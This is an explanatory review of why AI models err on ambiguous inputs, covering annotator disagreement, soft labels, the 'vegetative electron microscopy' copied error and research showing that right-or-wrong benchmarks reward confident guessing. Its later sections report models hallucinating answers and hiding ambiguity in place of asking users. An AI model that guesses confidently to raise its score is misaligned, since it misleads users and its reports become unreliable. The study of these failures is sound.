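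Tang and colleagues found that larger models gave more of the valid answers to ambiguous questions, but even the strongest model they tested fell well short of giving them all. They then ran a stricter test on 100 carefully checked examples. For each model, they noted which valid answers it could reliably give when the question spelled out the intended reading, then checked whether it gave the same answers when the question was left ambiguous.

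Fifty samples from GPT-5.5 produced exactly the right set of answers for 21% of the questions, and a single request to list all plausible answers did so for 35%. This scoring was strict, since an extra answer counted as a failure just as a missing one did. With partial credit, the samples averaged 62% and the list 68%. Even so, sampling a model many times is an unreliable way to find out which readings of a question it can handle.

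In ordinary use, few people take fifty samples or ask for a list. Saparina and Lapata (2025) observe in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* that large language models often commit to one reading without mentioning the others. Tang and colleagues cite work by Su and Cardie in which models often identified a question as ambiguous when asked directly, but otherwise just answered it. Missing context alone can't explain this, since the models had enough information to detect the ambiguity. One proposed explanation is that developers reward models for guessing.

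Saparina and Lapata trained models to answer an ambiguous request with a list of interpretations, each followed by its own answer. They rewarded the models for covering the valid answers to ambiguous requests and for not inventing alternative interpretations of clear ones. The models covered more valid answers than the comparison methods did.

Tang and colleagues use a check that needs no further training. They ask the model for possible answers and have it write a clearer question for each one. They then ask the model each clearer question several times and keep the original answer if the model gives it reliably. The check matched the set of answers available to the model better than the alternatives did in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. It can't catch a false answer that the model gives consistently or recover an answer that the model never proposed.

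These methods weaken any claim that a fixed error is inevitable. The argument still applies to a program that must fill a single date field, and to the many systems whose designers never ask for a second interpretation.

### The case of "vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is a well-known example of how a lost piece of layout can turn into a lasting error. It sounds like a laboratory technique, but no such technique exists. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers withdrawn research, reported in February 2025 that nearly two dozen articles contained the phrase or a close variant. In 2022, a Russian chemist who writes under a pseudonym had flagged its use in a paper on removing ibuprofen from wastewater. Springer Nature retracted that paper in 2024, citing several problems, including compromised peer review.

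Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for scientific fraud, suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. The word "vegetative" appears in the left column, in a passage about cell walls, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across the page joins them. When Retraction Watch published a picture of the page, several readers objected that the phrase wasn't there, because they had read each column separately without noticing that the page could be read another way.

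Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) describe a second source of the phrase in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*. Two papers from 2017 and 2019 used it in English captions and abstracts, and it had turned up in Iranian research. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. A translator or program that misread the dot would produce the nonsense phrase without drawing on the 1959 page.

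Snoswell and colleagues then tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving each model snippets of the original 1950s papers to continue. GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models, did not produce the phrase. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a model released in 2026, so it is unclear whether those models still make the error.

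The tests are direct evidence that some models could reproduce the phrase. Much of the rest of the story is inference:

- The two columns are there to see, but the claim that this page put the phrase into the training data began as Magazinov's conjecture. The completion tests make it more plausible.
- The Farsi explanation fits the spelling and the Iranian papers, but nobody has shown how the authors of those papers came to write the phrase.
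- Snoswell and colleagues identify Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, as the most likely route into the models. They compared what is known about different models' training data, and Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* explains that they could do so for GPT-3 because OpenAI had named Common Crawl as a source. But GPT-3 was also far larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more, so the training data may not be the only relevant difference.
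- The phrase became more common in papers during the 2020s, and authors may have copied it from AI-generated text. The completion tests can't confirm this, and the papers from 2017 and 2019 came out before GPT-3 existed.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1044* rightly describes the digitisation error as alleged and the contamination of the training data as possible. The prompts also limit what the tests can establish, because a model that continues a damaged passage in the damaged form may have memorised it, and might still write "scanning electron microscopy" when a student asks about laboratory methods.

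The case only partly fits the missing-context view, because it concerns lost layout rather than a category label. An ambiguous date reaches the model with two correct labels in a 60/40 split. Here, if Magazinov is right, the digitising software had already produced a single, wrong reading, so the model received no correct alternative from that scan. In both cases, the deciding information, an address or a column break, disappeared before training began.

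Jokes are closer to ambiguous labels, because the same words can be meant seriously or not. Freethink mentions that Google's AI encouraged people to put glue on pizza. The news site 404 Media traced that advice to a joke on Reddit. The system may have retrieved the post while answering rather than learned it in training, but either way it treated a joke as a recommendation.

People can also invent a context for a label that has none. When Retraction Watch asked the publisher Elsevier about the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in one of its journals, a spokesperson said it was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The structures were cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction. Correcting the training data is harder because, as Snoswell and colleagues point out, a filter that removed every page containing the phrase would also remove the articles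 that explain the mistake.

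## The view that disagreement is information

An ambiguous invoice date has one right answer, which the sender knows, but many labels have no such answer. If two of three careful people call a joke sexist and the third doesn't, there may be nobody who could tell them who is right. On the view that disagreement is information, the 2–1 split is worth recording. A dataset that stores only "sexist" discards the split, and a model trained on it learns the majority's reading as though it were a fact about the joke.

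In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty gave a radical version of this view. They call the ideal of a single truth a fallacy and claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, and closest to agreement and consensus. Their alternative, "crowd truth", is to ask many people about the same sentence and treat the spread of their answers as a measure of the "range of reasonable interpretations". According to *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), datasets usually miss this range because projects hire too few annotators or combine their answers in a way that hides it.

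Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, makes the narrower claim that a single gold label is fine for "Does this image contain a bird?", because people agree on the answer, but often makes no sense for "Is this comment toxic?" or for deciding whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no as a reply to "Everything ok?" Plank proposed the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing answers cannot all be right. She objects that datasets store one answer, developers train models to give it, and evaluators mark every other answer wrong. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research published between 2020 and 2025, call the result a "consensus trap".

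Plank's version is easier to defend. Annotators may split over an invoice date, but the date itself is not relative to anyone.

### Disagreement that survives more raters

If disagreement is only noise, it should resolve into one answer as more people vote. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this with 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets. For each pair, they asked 50 people to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first, on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

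Noise should scatter the ratings around a single value, whereas two ways of reading a pair should produce two clusters. For each pair, the researchers held back ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one that allowed a single cluster and one that allowed several. They then checked which model better predicted the held-back ratings, since a cluster that arose by accident would probably not help to predict new people's answers.

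For 20% of the pairs, the second model found a second cluster with more than a fifth of the total weight, and the extra clusters tended to improve the predictions. In one such pair, people differed over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Most pairs had a single cluster, though, so averaging their ratings would do little harm.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 items from two datasets, SNLI and MNLI. They chose items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. They wanted to study disagreement, so they couldn't use it to detect careless workers. Instead, they gave applicants an entry test of easy items, which 39.9% failed, and later mixed more easy items in with the real ones.

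Two of their items show how little five votes can reveal:

| Situation | Statement | Original five labels | New hundred labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone glides at sunrise under a huge parachute | "The person is falling to safety with the parachute" | 3 "true", 2 "can't tell" | 50 "true", 50 "can't tell" |
| A woman on a bench wears headphones | "A woman is listening to music" | 3 "true", 2 "can't tell" | 7 "true", 93 "can't tell" |

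More votes settled the second item, as the noise view predicts, and reversed its gold label, but they left the first exactly divided. The majority label changed for 25% of the selected SNLI items and 32% of the selected MNLI items. Those items make up only 4% and 5% of the full development sets.

Missing context might explain such splits, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this too. They showed raters pairs of words, such as "boating" and "picnicking", alone, in sentences or with a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose with more context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which alone could increase the variance, and the researchers call the result exploratory. They suggest that people interpret words similarly when they see them alone, but disagree more when they have more to reason about.

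This is consistent with the account of the invoices. Context reduces disagreement when it contains the deciding fact, as the sender's address does for the date on an invoice. A paragraph about canals doesn't settle whether boating involves a picnic, and for some questions there may be no deciding fact.

### Training on the split

A developer who wants to keep the disagreement can change the training target. With a hard label, a comment that two of three annotators called sexist has the target "sexist" with probability 1. A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer, so the target is 2/3. If the model gives "sexist" a probability of *q*, the two losses are

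hard: −ln *q*

soft: −(2/3) ln *q* − (1/3) ln(1 − *q*)

| Model's probability of "sexist" | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.67 | 0.405 | 0.637 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.838 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.542 |

The hard label rewards the model for becoming ever more certain. The soft label penalises it for going much above two-thirds.

A model trained on hard labels can still learn how often readers disagree, because it learns from many similar items. Suppose any reader has a two-thirds chance of calling a certain kind of comment sexist. If one annotator labels each comment, about 67% of the labels will be "sexist", and the model can learn roughly the right proportion. If three annotators vote on each comment, 74% of the majority labels will be "sexist", and with eleven annotators 88% will be. Majority voting removes mistakes on clear items,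 but it also makes contested items look more settled than they are.

A soft label records how many people disagreed but not who they were. Another method gives the model a separate output for each annotator and trains each output on that person's labels. The model can learn, for example, that one annotator objects to insults and another to remarks about women's duties, even if both object equally often.

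Neither method changes the program's final answer by itself if the decoding rule still picks the likelier label.

### Separating unclear items from differences between people

Chew and colleagues extended their equation for labelling error to allow for valid differences between annotators. Each annotator *i* has their own true label for item *j*, *μ*<sub>j</sub> + *δ*<sub>ij</sub>, instead of a shared one, *μ*<sub>j</sub>. The term *δ*<sub>ij</sub> is a stable difference in how that person reads the item. They tested this on VariErr NLI, whose four annotators had judged one another's explanations and their own without knowing who wrote them.

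The results depended on what counted as an error. When an error meant a label that differed from the consensus, ambiguity multiplied the odds of one by nine, which by the researchers' estimates raises the chance of an error on an otherwise typical item from about 6% to about 35%. However, they had used the annotations to identify the ambiguous items, so some of this link was a product of the method. When an error meant a label that the same annotator later rejected, ambiguity lowered the odds by about a third. Annotators generally stood by their readings of ambiguous items, even when others disagreed.

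Chew and colleagues then analysed 7,710 judgements of whether a label was valid, to see what made a judge more or less likely to accept one.

| Source of variation | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| Who judged the label | 1.16 |
| Which item it was | 0.94 |
| The particular pairing of judge and labeller | 0.23 |
| Who gave the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe these data better than a single shared truth. I find the evidence more mixed. By their criterion, individual truths should make the variance from labellers and pairings much larger than the variance from items, but here both are smaller. The judges account for the largest share, but that could be because some were stricter than others. Four annotators are also too few to estimate reliably how much people differ. Chew and colleagues describe their test as evidence rather than proof, and they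 note that two annotators may agree because they share a bad shortcut.

### Sexist comments in three Arabic dialects

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) examines what happens to models when annotators disagree. The researchers collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. The three annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. The researchers trained two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, on majority labels, soft labels and individual annotators' labels. They also gave the annotators' definition of sexism to GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and to four Arabic-centred models.

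MARBERT, AraBERT and GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed with the majority label on 30–45% of the contested comments, compared with 9–23% of the unanimous ones. On a contested comment, an annotator picked at random also disagrees with the majority a third of the time. Much of the models' measured error on these comments may therefore be the same disagreement found among annotators, which the majority label leaves out.

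The models also made different kinds of errors. Most of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors (71–86%) were false alarms. The researchers examined 89 false alarms on comments that the two trained models had classified correctly. Of these comments, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, such as one saying that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. All three annotators had judged 23 of the 35 not sexist. The trained models more often missed sexism without open insults, such as a comment that a wife's duty is obedience. Yet AraBERT and GPT-5.6 Terra had similar overall scores, 0.771 and 0.799 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

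These results only partly support the claim that models inherit the majority's reading. GPT-5.6 Terra was not trained on these labels, and its labels for modesty advice often differed from those of all three annotators, so keeping the individual votes would not have prevented that error. Some errors seem to come from missing context instead. All four systems in the error analysis missed 14 comments that the majority had labeled sexist, and six of those depended on the video or surrounding thread, which the models did not receive.

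Training on soft labels helped less than the loss table might suggest. It made no clear difference to how often the models matched the majority. On contested comments, it brought their probabilities closer to the annotators' split in seven of eight combinations of model and test set, but on unanimous comments it moved them further away in six of the eight. The models seem to have become less certain about everything rather than learning which comments divide people.

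A further test supports this reading. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, the trained models were more uncertain about the contested one only 58–67% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and a simple model based on word frequencies scored 59–60%. The small panels may have made the task harder. If 90% of native speakers would call a comment harmless, a random panel of three will disagree about it 27% of the time, so many comments counted as contested may be ones that most speakers would agree on.

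### Ambiguity collapse

People sometimes need to argue about what a term means. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a term has several legitimate interpretations and a large language model settles on one, bypassing the ways people usually debate and justify its meaning. They exclude words with one clearly correct sense in context.

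One of their examples is an Iowa school district that had to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts". In 2023, it used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. The Bible is a borderline case because some passages allude to such acts. A yes or no from the model hides this ambiguity, and nobody has to defend where the line is drawn.

People and institutions settle ambiguous terms all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to treat models differently:

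- Models are cheap and always available, so many people bring their questions to the same system.
- People may be more likely to treat a model's confident answer as final than to treat a person's that way.
- Courts and professional bodies have procedures and named authors, and others can appeal or criticise their decisions. A model's answer usually comes with neither.

They divide the possible harms into three levels. The first concerns the process of interpretation, as when people lose the chance or skill to deliberate. The second concerns the answer itself, which may leave out reasonable alternatives or present a value judgement as neutral. For instance, a hiring manager who asks a model for the most "qualified" candidate may get a name without learning which meaning of "qualified" the model used. The third concerns society, where one reading may become the default because people reuse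 the model's output, including as labels in new datasets.

On this account, making models more consistent doesn't solve the problem. He and colleagues had several models apply the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. The models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counted as humanity's benefit. He and colleagues propose tightening the rules, or how models interpret them, until the disagreement goes away. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that reasonable people also disagree about such questions, and that unanimity among models might be worse because it would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.

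The argument is conceptual and includes no experiment, so how often these harms occur is an open question. It also seems stronger for hiring than for court rulings. A rejected job applicant may never learn that a model interpreted "qualified" at all. An American judge asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, but judges still have to give reasons that other courts can examine. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful.

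Soft labels would not solve this problem. A model trained on them can estimate that two-thirds of people would call a comment sexist, but that estimate leaves out the reasons on either side.

### Telling carelessness from real differences

Disagreement can persist among many raters even when one answer is right. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) studied sentences like "She started the book", which leave the reader to supply an action such as reading or writing. Annotators disagreed even though usually only one label was correct, and the study attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario. A hundred raters could share that difficulty, so persistent disagreement does not prove that both answers are valid.

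Defenders of the view reply that they can check for carelessness separately. Bazaid and Zubiaga hid clear-cut comments among the real ones, and each annotator got at least 95.3% of them right. When a comment reappeared in a later batch, annotators repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time on average. These checks make carelessness an unlikely explanation for most disagreements, but accuracy on clear-cut comments doesn't show whether someone judged a borderline comment well.

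Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to separate the two kinds of disagreement statistically. Like Dawid and Skene's method, theirs estimates annotators' reliability and the true labels together, but it allows each group of annotators to have its own true label for an item. It assumes that labels arise as follows:

1. Each item has one correct label for each group, such as an age group or a nationality.
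2. Each annotator has a fixed probability of answering sincerely, and a sincere annotator always gives their group's label.
3. Otherwise, the annotator picks a label from personal habit, whatever the item is. The paper calls this "spam", though it includes honest mistakes.

The method then estimates the labels and reliabilities that best explain the recorded answers. If reliable members of a minority group give the same unusual label, the method tends to keep it as that group's view. If someone often contradicts their own group, the method gives their answers less weight.

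Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, methods that infer one label per item got worse at recovering the minority's views, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that doesn't account for groups. They also report that models trained on real data performed significantly better when NUTMEG had processed the labels.

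The simulation favoured NUTMEG because the simulated annotators followed the method's assumptions. The test was still hard in one respect, because with five labels per item and a 20% minority, about a third of the items would have no label from the minority, and NUTMEG has to infer the minority's view of them from other items. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement between the groups when there was very little and underestimated it when there was a lot.

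NUTMEG helps with ambiguous labels only if its annotator groups match the different readings. Grouping annotators by country would probably work for "04/05/2026", but it might not help with the parachute item, where people who disagree may have no recorded characteristic in common. NUTMEG would then treat one of two reasonable readings as spam.

### Systems that must give one answer

A moderator has to remove a comment or leave it up, and a payment system needs one date. This is a good reason to produce one answer at the end, but a weaker one for discarding annotators' disagreement before training. Suppose a platform wants to remove a comment only if at least 80% of readers would find it sexist. It can't apply that rule if its model has learned to treat a 2–1 vote as certainty. With accurate probabilities, it would leave up a comment that only two-thirds of readers would find sexist.

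Predicting each annotator's answer could help the platform decide whose judgement to follow, but the predictions can be poor. On the measure used in Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, the models with a separate output for each annotator were worse at finding contested comments than a rule that called every comment contested. When GPT-5.6 Terra imitated individual annotators from eight examples each, its error rate fell for the Saudi and Egyptian annotators but rose from 20.6% to 23.7% for the Moroccan ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga caution that results from so few examples don't discredit the approach in general. But even perfect predictions would have represented only nine people, all aged between 20 and 31.

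A platform could also send contested cases to people. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a proposal in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same content policy to each case. If the verdicts differ, the system passes the case to the people who write the policy. They could then debate the cases that need it, provided the model's inconsistency matches human disagreement. The Arabic study gives some reason to doubt that it does. When GPT-5.6 Terra estimated how many annotators would call a comment sexist, its averaged estimates usually identified the contested comments no better than the word-frequency model did.

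## The view that models are rewarded for guessing

On the view that models are rewarded for guessing, ambiguous labels are only part of the cause of systematic error. Missing context can leave a model unsure whether "04/05/2026" on an invoice falls in April or May, but it commits to one reading because training and testing give more credit for a confident answer than for a question. The model could instead ask the user where the invoice came from or reply that it can't tell. Researchers call both responses abstention.

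*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for this view. The same four researchers, three of them from OpenAI, added experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Both papers are about hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. In one example, the researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. All three invented an expansion, such as "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and none asked for more context.

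### Errors that arise in pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that it leads to errors even if every statement in the training text is true. Their proof compares two tasks, producing a valid answer and recognising one:

1. Collect plausible answers to a question. Some are valid and the rest are errors.
2. Build a test in which half the items are valid answers from the training text and half are errors picked at random.
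3. Turn the language model into a classifier. It accepts an answer as valid if the model gives that answer a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors.
4. Compare how often this classifier is wrong with how often the model produces an error when it writes an answer itself.

The result is

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid answers. The term *δ* measures one kind of miscalibration and is usually small after pretraining. A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier is wrong on 20% of such items and *δ* is close to zero, the model will give a wrong date at least 39% of the time.

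A model could avoid every error by always replying "I don't know", but it would then predict ordinary text very badly, and pretraining penalises that.

The classifier does worst on facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model has to have seen it to know it. Kalai and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appeared at all.

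These errors differ from the ones that ambiguous labels cause. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. That is closer to random error. In the invoice example, the model has learned two candidate dates and outputs the more likely one every time. The proof explains why a model answers when it lacks a fact, but not why it repeats the same wrong answer.

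Kalai and colleagues give errors copied from the sources only a small role. They list them under "garbage in, garbage out", alongside other causes of error such as problems too hard to compute and questions unlike any in the training data. They don't treat copied errors formally because the mechanism is obvious, but they expect these errors to push error rates above the minimum that the proof guarantees. Later training removes some of them, such as common misconceptions. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a copied error, but the invoice date is not, because every label in that example was correct.

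### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to measure progress hinder this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake.

Suppose a model is 60% confident that the invoice date is 4 May. On such a test, answering "4 May" earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0. If the test also deducted three points for a wrong answer, the guess would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and abstaining would be better. In general, a guess that is right with probability *p*, on a test with a penalty of *L*, earns on average

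*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for a guess at 60% confidence | Score for abstaining | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | 0 | 90% |

A test designer can also choose the minimum confidence, *t*, at which a model should answer, and set the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*). (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75% confidence, but its own formula gives 3.) With no penalty, guessing raises the expected score at any confidence above zero, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than "I don't know".

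Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could still score below an answer that contains factual errors.

The 2026 paper shows how this can mislead someone comparing two models. It reports results for OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row of this table applies a penalty of one point to the published percentages.

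| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Average score with no penalty | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Average score with a penalty of 1 | −0.56 | −0.05 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Deducting more than about 0.08 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

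How often GPT-5-mini declined to answer also depended on the prompt. When told that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should guess if unsure, it left 1.5% of the questions unanswered. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions. Kalai and colleagues use the term "open rubric" for scoring rules stated in the question itself. They recommend adding open rubrics to existing benchmarks instead of building more hallucination tests, because developers can ignore the new tests if the main ones still reward guessing.

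They also gave open rubrics to four larger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models nearly always abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they didn't abstain enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them.

Errors fell when each model answered twice and withheld both answers if they disagreed. This safeguard lowered ordinary accuracy for all four models, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With open rubrics, it improved every model's score. The safeguard suits invented birthdays, which change from one attempt to the next, but it would do little for the invoice, where both answers would be the same.

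Guessing provably raises a model's expected score on these tests, but it is harder to establish whether the tests taught models to guess. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains the model on rewards. This fits their account, but reinforcement learning changes many things at once. Saparina and Lapata's experiment is more direct evidence, since rewarding models for covering several readings of a request led them to cover more.

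### Whether models notice ambiguity

A better reward for abstaining helps only if a model can tell when to abstain, and in 2023 it looked doubtful that models could. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 sentence pairs, about a third of them ambiguous. For example, "John and Anna are married" can mean that they are married to each other or that each has a spouse. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rewrite ambiguous sentences so that each reading was clear, crowdworkers judged 32% of its attempts correct, compared with 90% of the rewrites in the dataset.

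People handled the same material much better. Nine workers labelled each ambiguous pair, and their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Once they saw the rewritten sentences, agreement rose to 0.67. Much of their disagreement came from the wording, and they could see both readings when someone pointed them out.

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues studied instructions that leave the task unclear in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. A model might be shown that "The duck is in the canyon" has the label X, but not whether X stands for an animal or an outdoor place. More examples gradually settle the question. The largest models trained on human feedback matched or beat people at working this out, while similarly large models without that training did worse. This complicates the claim that later training is to blame, because here it helped models use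 the context they had. But the test accepted only X or Y as an answer, so people and models with too little information to decide had to guess, and they got no credit for pointing out that the task was unclear.

Later experiments looked inside the models. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) started from 40 ambiguous sentences and changed a word or the word order to build a dataset of 1,529 sentences, including the originals. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" is ambiguous because either of them could have the telescope. It stays ambiguous with "binoculars" but not with "book", because a book can't help the man see. The researchers asked four small models, of roughly seven billion parameters each, whether each sentence was ambiguous. On the sentences with ambiguous grammar, about half of the variants were ambiguous, and the models were right between 36% and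 53% of the time, about as often as random guessing would be. Gemma, the most accurate, answered "yes" to almost every sentence.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the numbers that two of the models computed internally while processing 142 variants of the telescope sentence. Some of these probes identified the ambiguous variants with at least 90% accuracy, which suggests the models held useful information that was missing from their answers.

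It is less clear how much the probes prove. In these variants, the final noun largely determines whether the sentence is ambiguous, so a probe that only distinguished viewing instruments from other objects would score well even if the model had no general representation of ambiguity. Karamolegkou and colleagues found no single internal direction that represented ambiguity, and they suspect that the models had partly memorised well-known textbook sentences.

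### Resolving ambiguity and detecting it

A useful assistant has to answer clear questions and notice unclear ones. In *CORRECT-DETECT*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) measured both with 1,930 sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", most readers take "he" to be Matthew. In "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him", "him" could be either man. The researchers asked models the same questions with different prompts.

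| System and prompt | Clear sentences answered correctly | Ambiguous sentences detected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question only | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, told it may answer "Ambiguous" | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o, asked if "the ambiguity here" can be resolved | 5.2% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, question only | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to reason step by step | 42.9% | 75.2% |
| o3, told it may answer "Ambiguous" | 41.6% | 73.2% |
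| People | 76.8% | 78.5% |

No prompt produced high scores on both measures. Shore and colleagues connect this to the argument about incentives and predict that models would quickly learn to score high on both if developers rewarded them for it.

Incentives could explain the first row, where GPT-4o picked a name for most of the ambiguous sentences. They explain the second row less well, because there the prompt allowed the model to abstain, and it failed to name the right person in more than half of the clear sentences. A model that could tell clear sentences from ambiguous ones wouldn't lose so much accuracy, which suggests that GPT-4o detected ambiguity only weakly.

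The comparison also favours people, who could answer "probably Matthew". The researchers counted that as correct on a clear sentence and as a detection on an ambiguous one. The models in the table could only choose between a name and "Ambiguous". The prompt with the most extreme result was also worded as if there were an ambiguity to resolve. Some of the clear sentences only lean towards one person, so flagging them isn't always a mistake. The trade-off is probably real, but these figures exaggerate the gap between models and people.

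### Asking the user

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether models ask for clarification when they could. It used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of which annotators had marked as ambiguous. AmbigQA lists the possible readings of questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Ten models answered the questions normally and, in a separate test, judged whether each question was ambiguous. The table shows five of the models.

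| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked for clarification when answering ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but hide it because training rewards direct answers. The models almost never asked for clarification (last column), which supports the claim that they hide ambiguity. The evidence that they recognise it is less convincing (middle column). GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also called 62% of the clear ones ambiguous, so its answers did little to distinguish the two. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but did so slightly more on clear questions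 (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones. The study also didn't vary the rewards, so its explanation for why models rarely ask is a hypothesis.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made eight of the ten ask even less often, and none asked more often. GPT-4o also called only 62% of ambiguous questions ambiguous, down from 80% without the passages. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. In a system that retrieves pages, a page that supports one reading may therefore hide the need to ask about the others.

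These models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may ask more often, but that would not be enough if their questions were poor. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) gave models programming tasks with ambiguous requirements and scored both their code and their questions. Even advanced models often failed to identify the missing information or to ask about it early. Letting a model reason at length before replying could improve its code but didn't reliably improve its questions. *ClarifyCodeBench* suggests that such models may reason internally when a short question would work better. A programmer who receives working code for the wrong requirement may not discover the mistake for some time.

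### When the default reading is the better answer

Critics of this view can reply that constant hedging is useless. With one prompt, GPT-4o detected 99.6% of Shore and colleagues' ambiguous sentences, but few people would want an assistant that answered only 5% of the clear ones. Su and Cardie cite earlier research finding that over half of the questions in Natural Questions, a large collection of real search queries, have several plausible readings, so an assistant that asked about every one of them would interrupt its users more than half the time.
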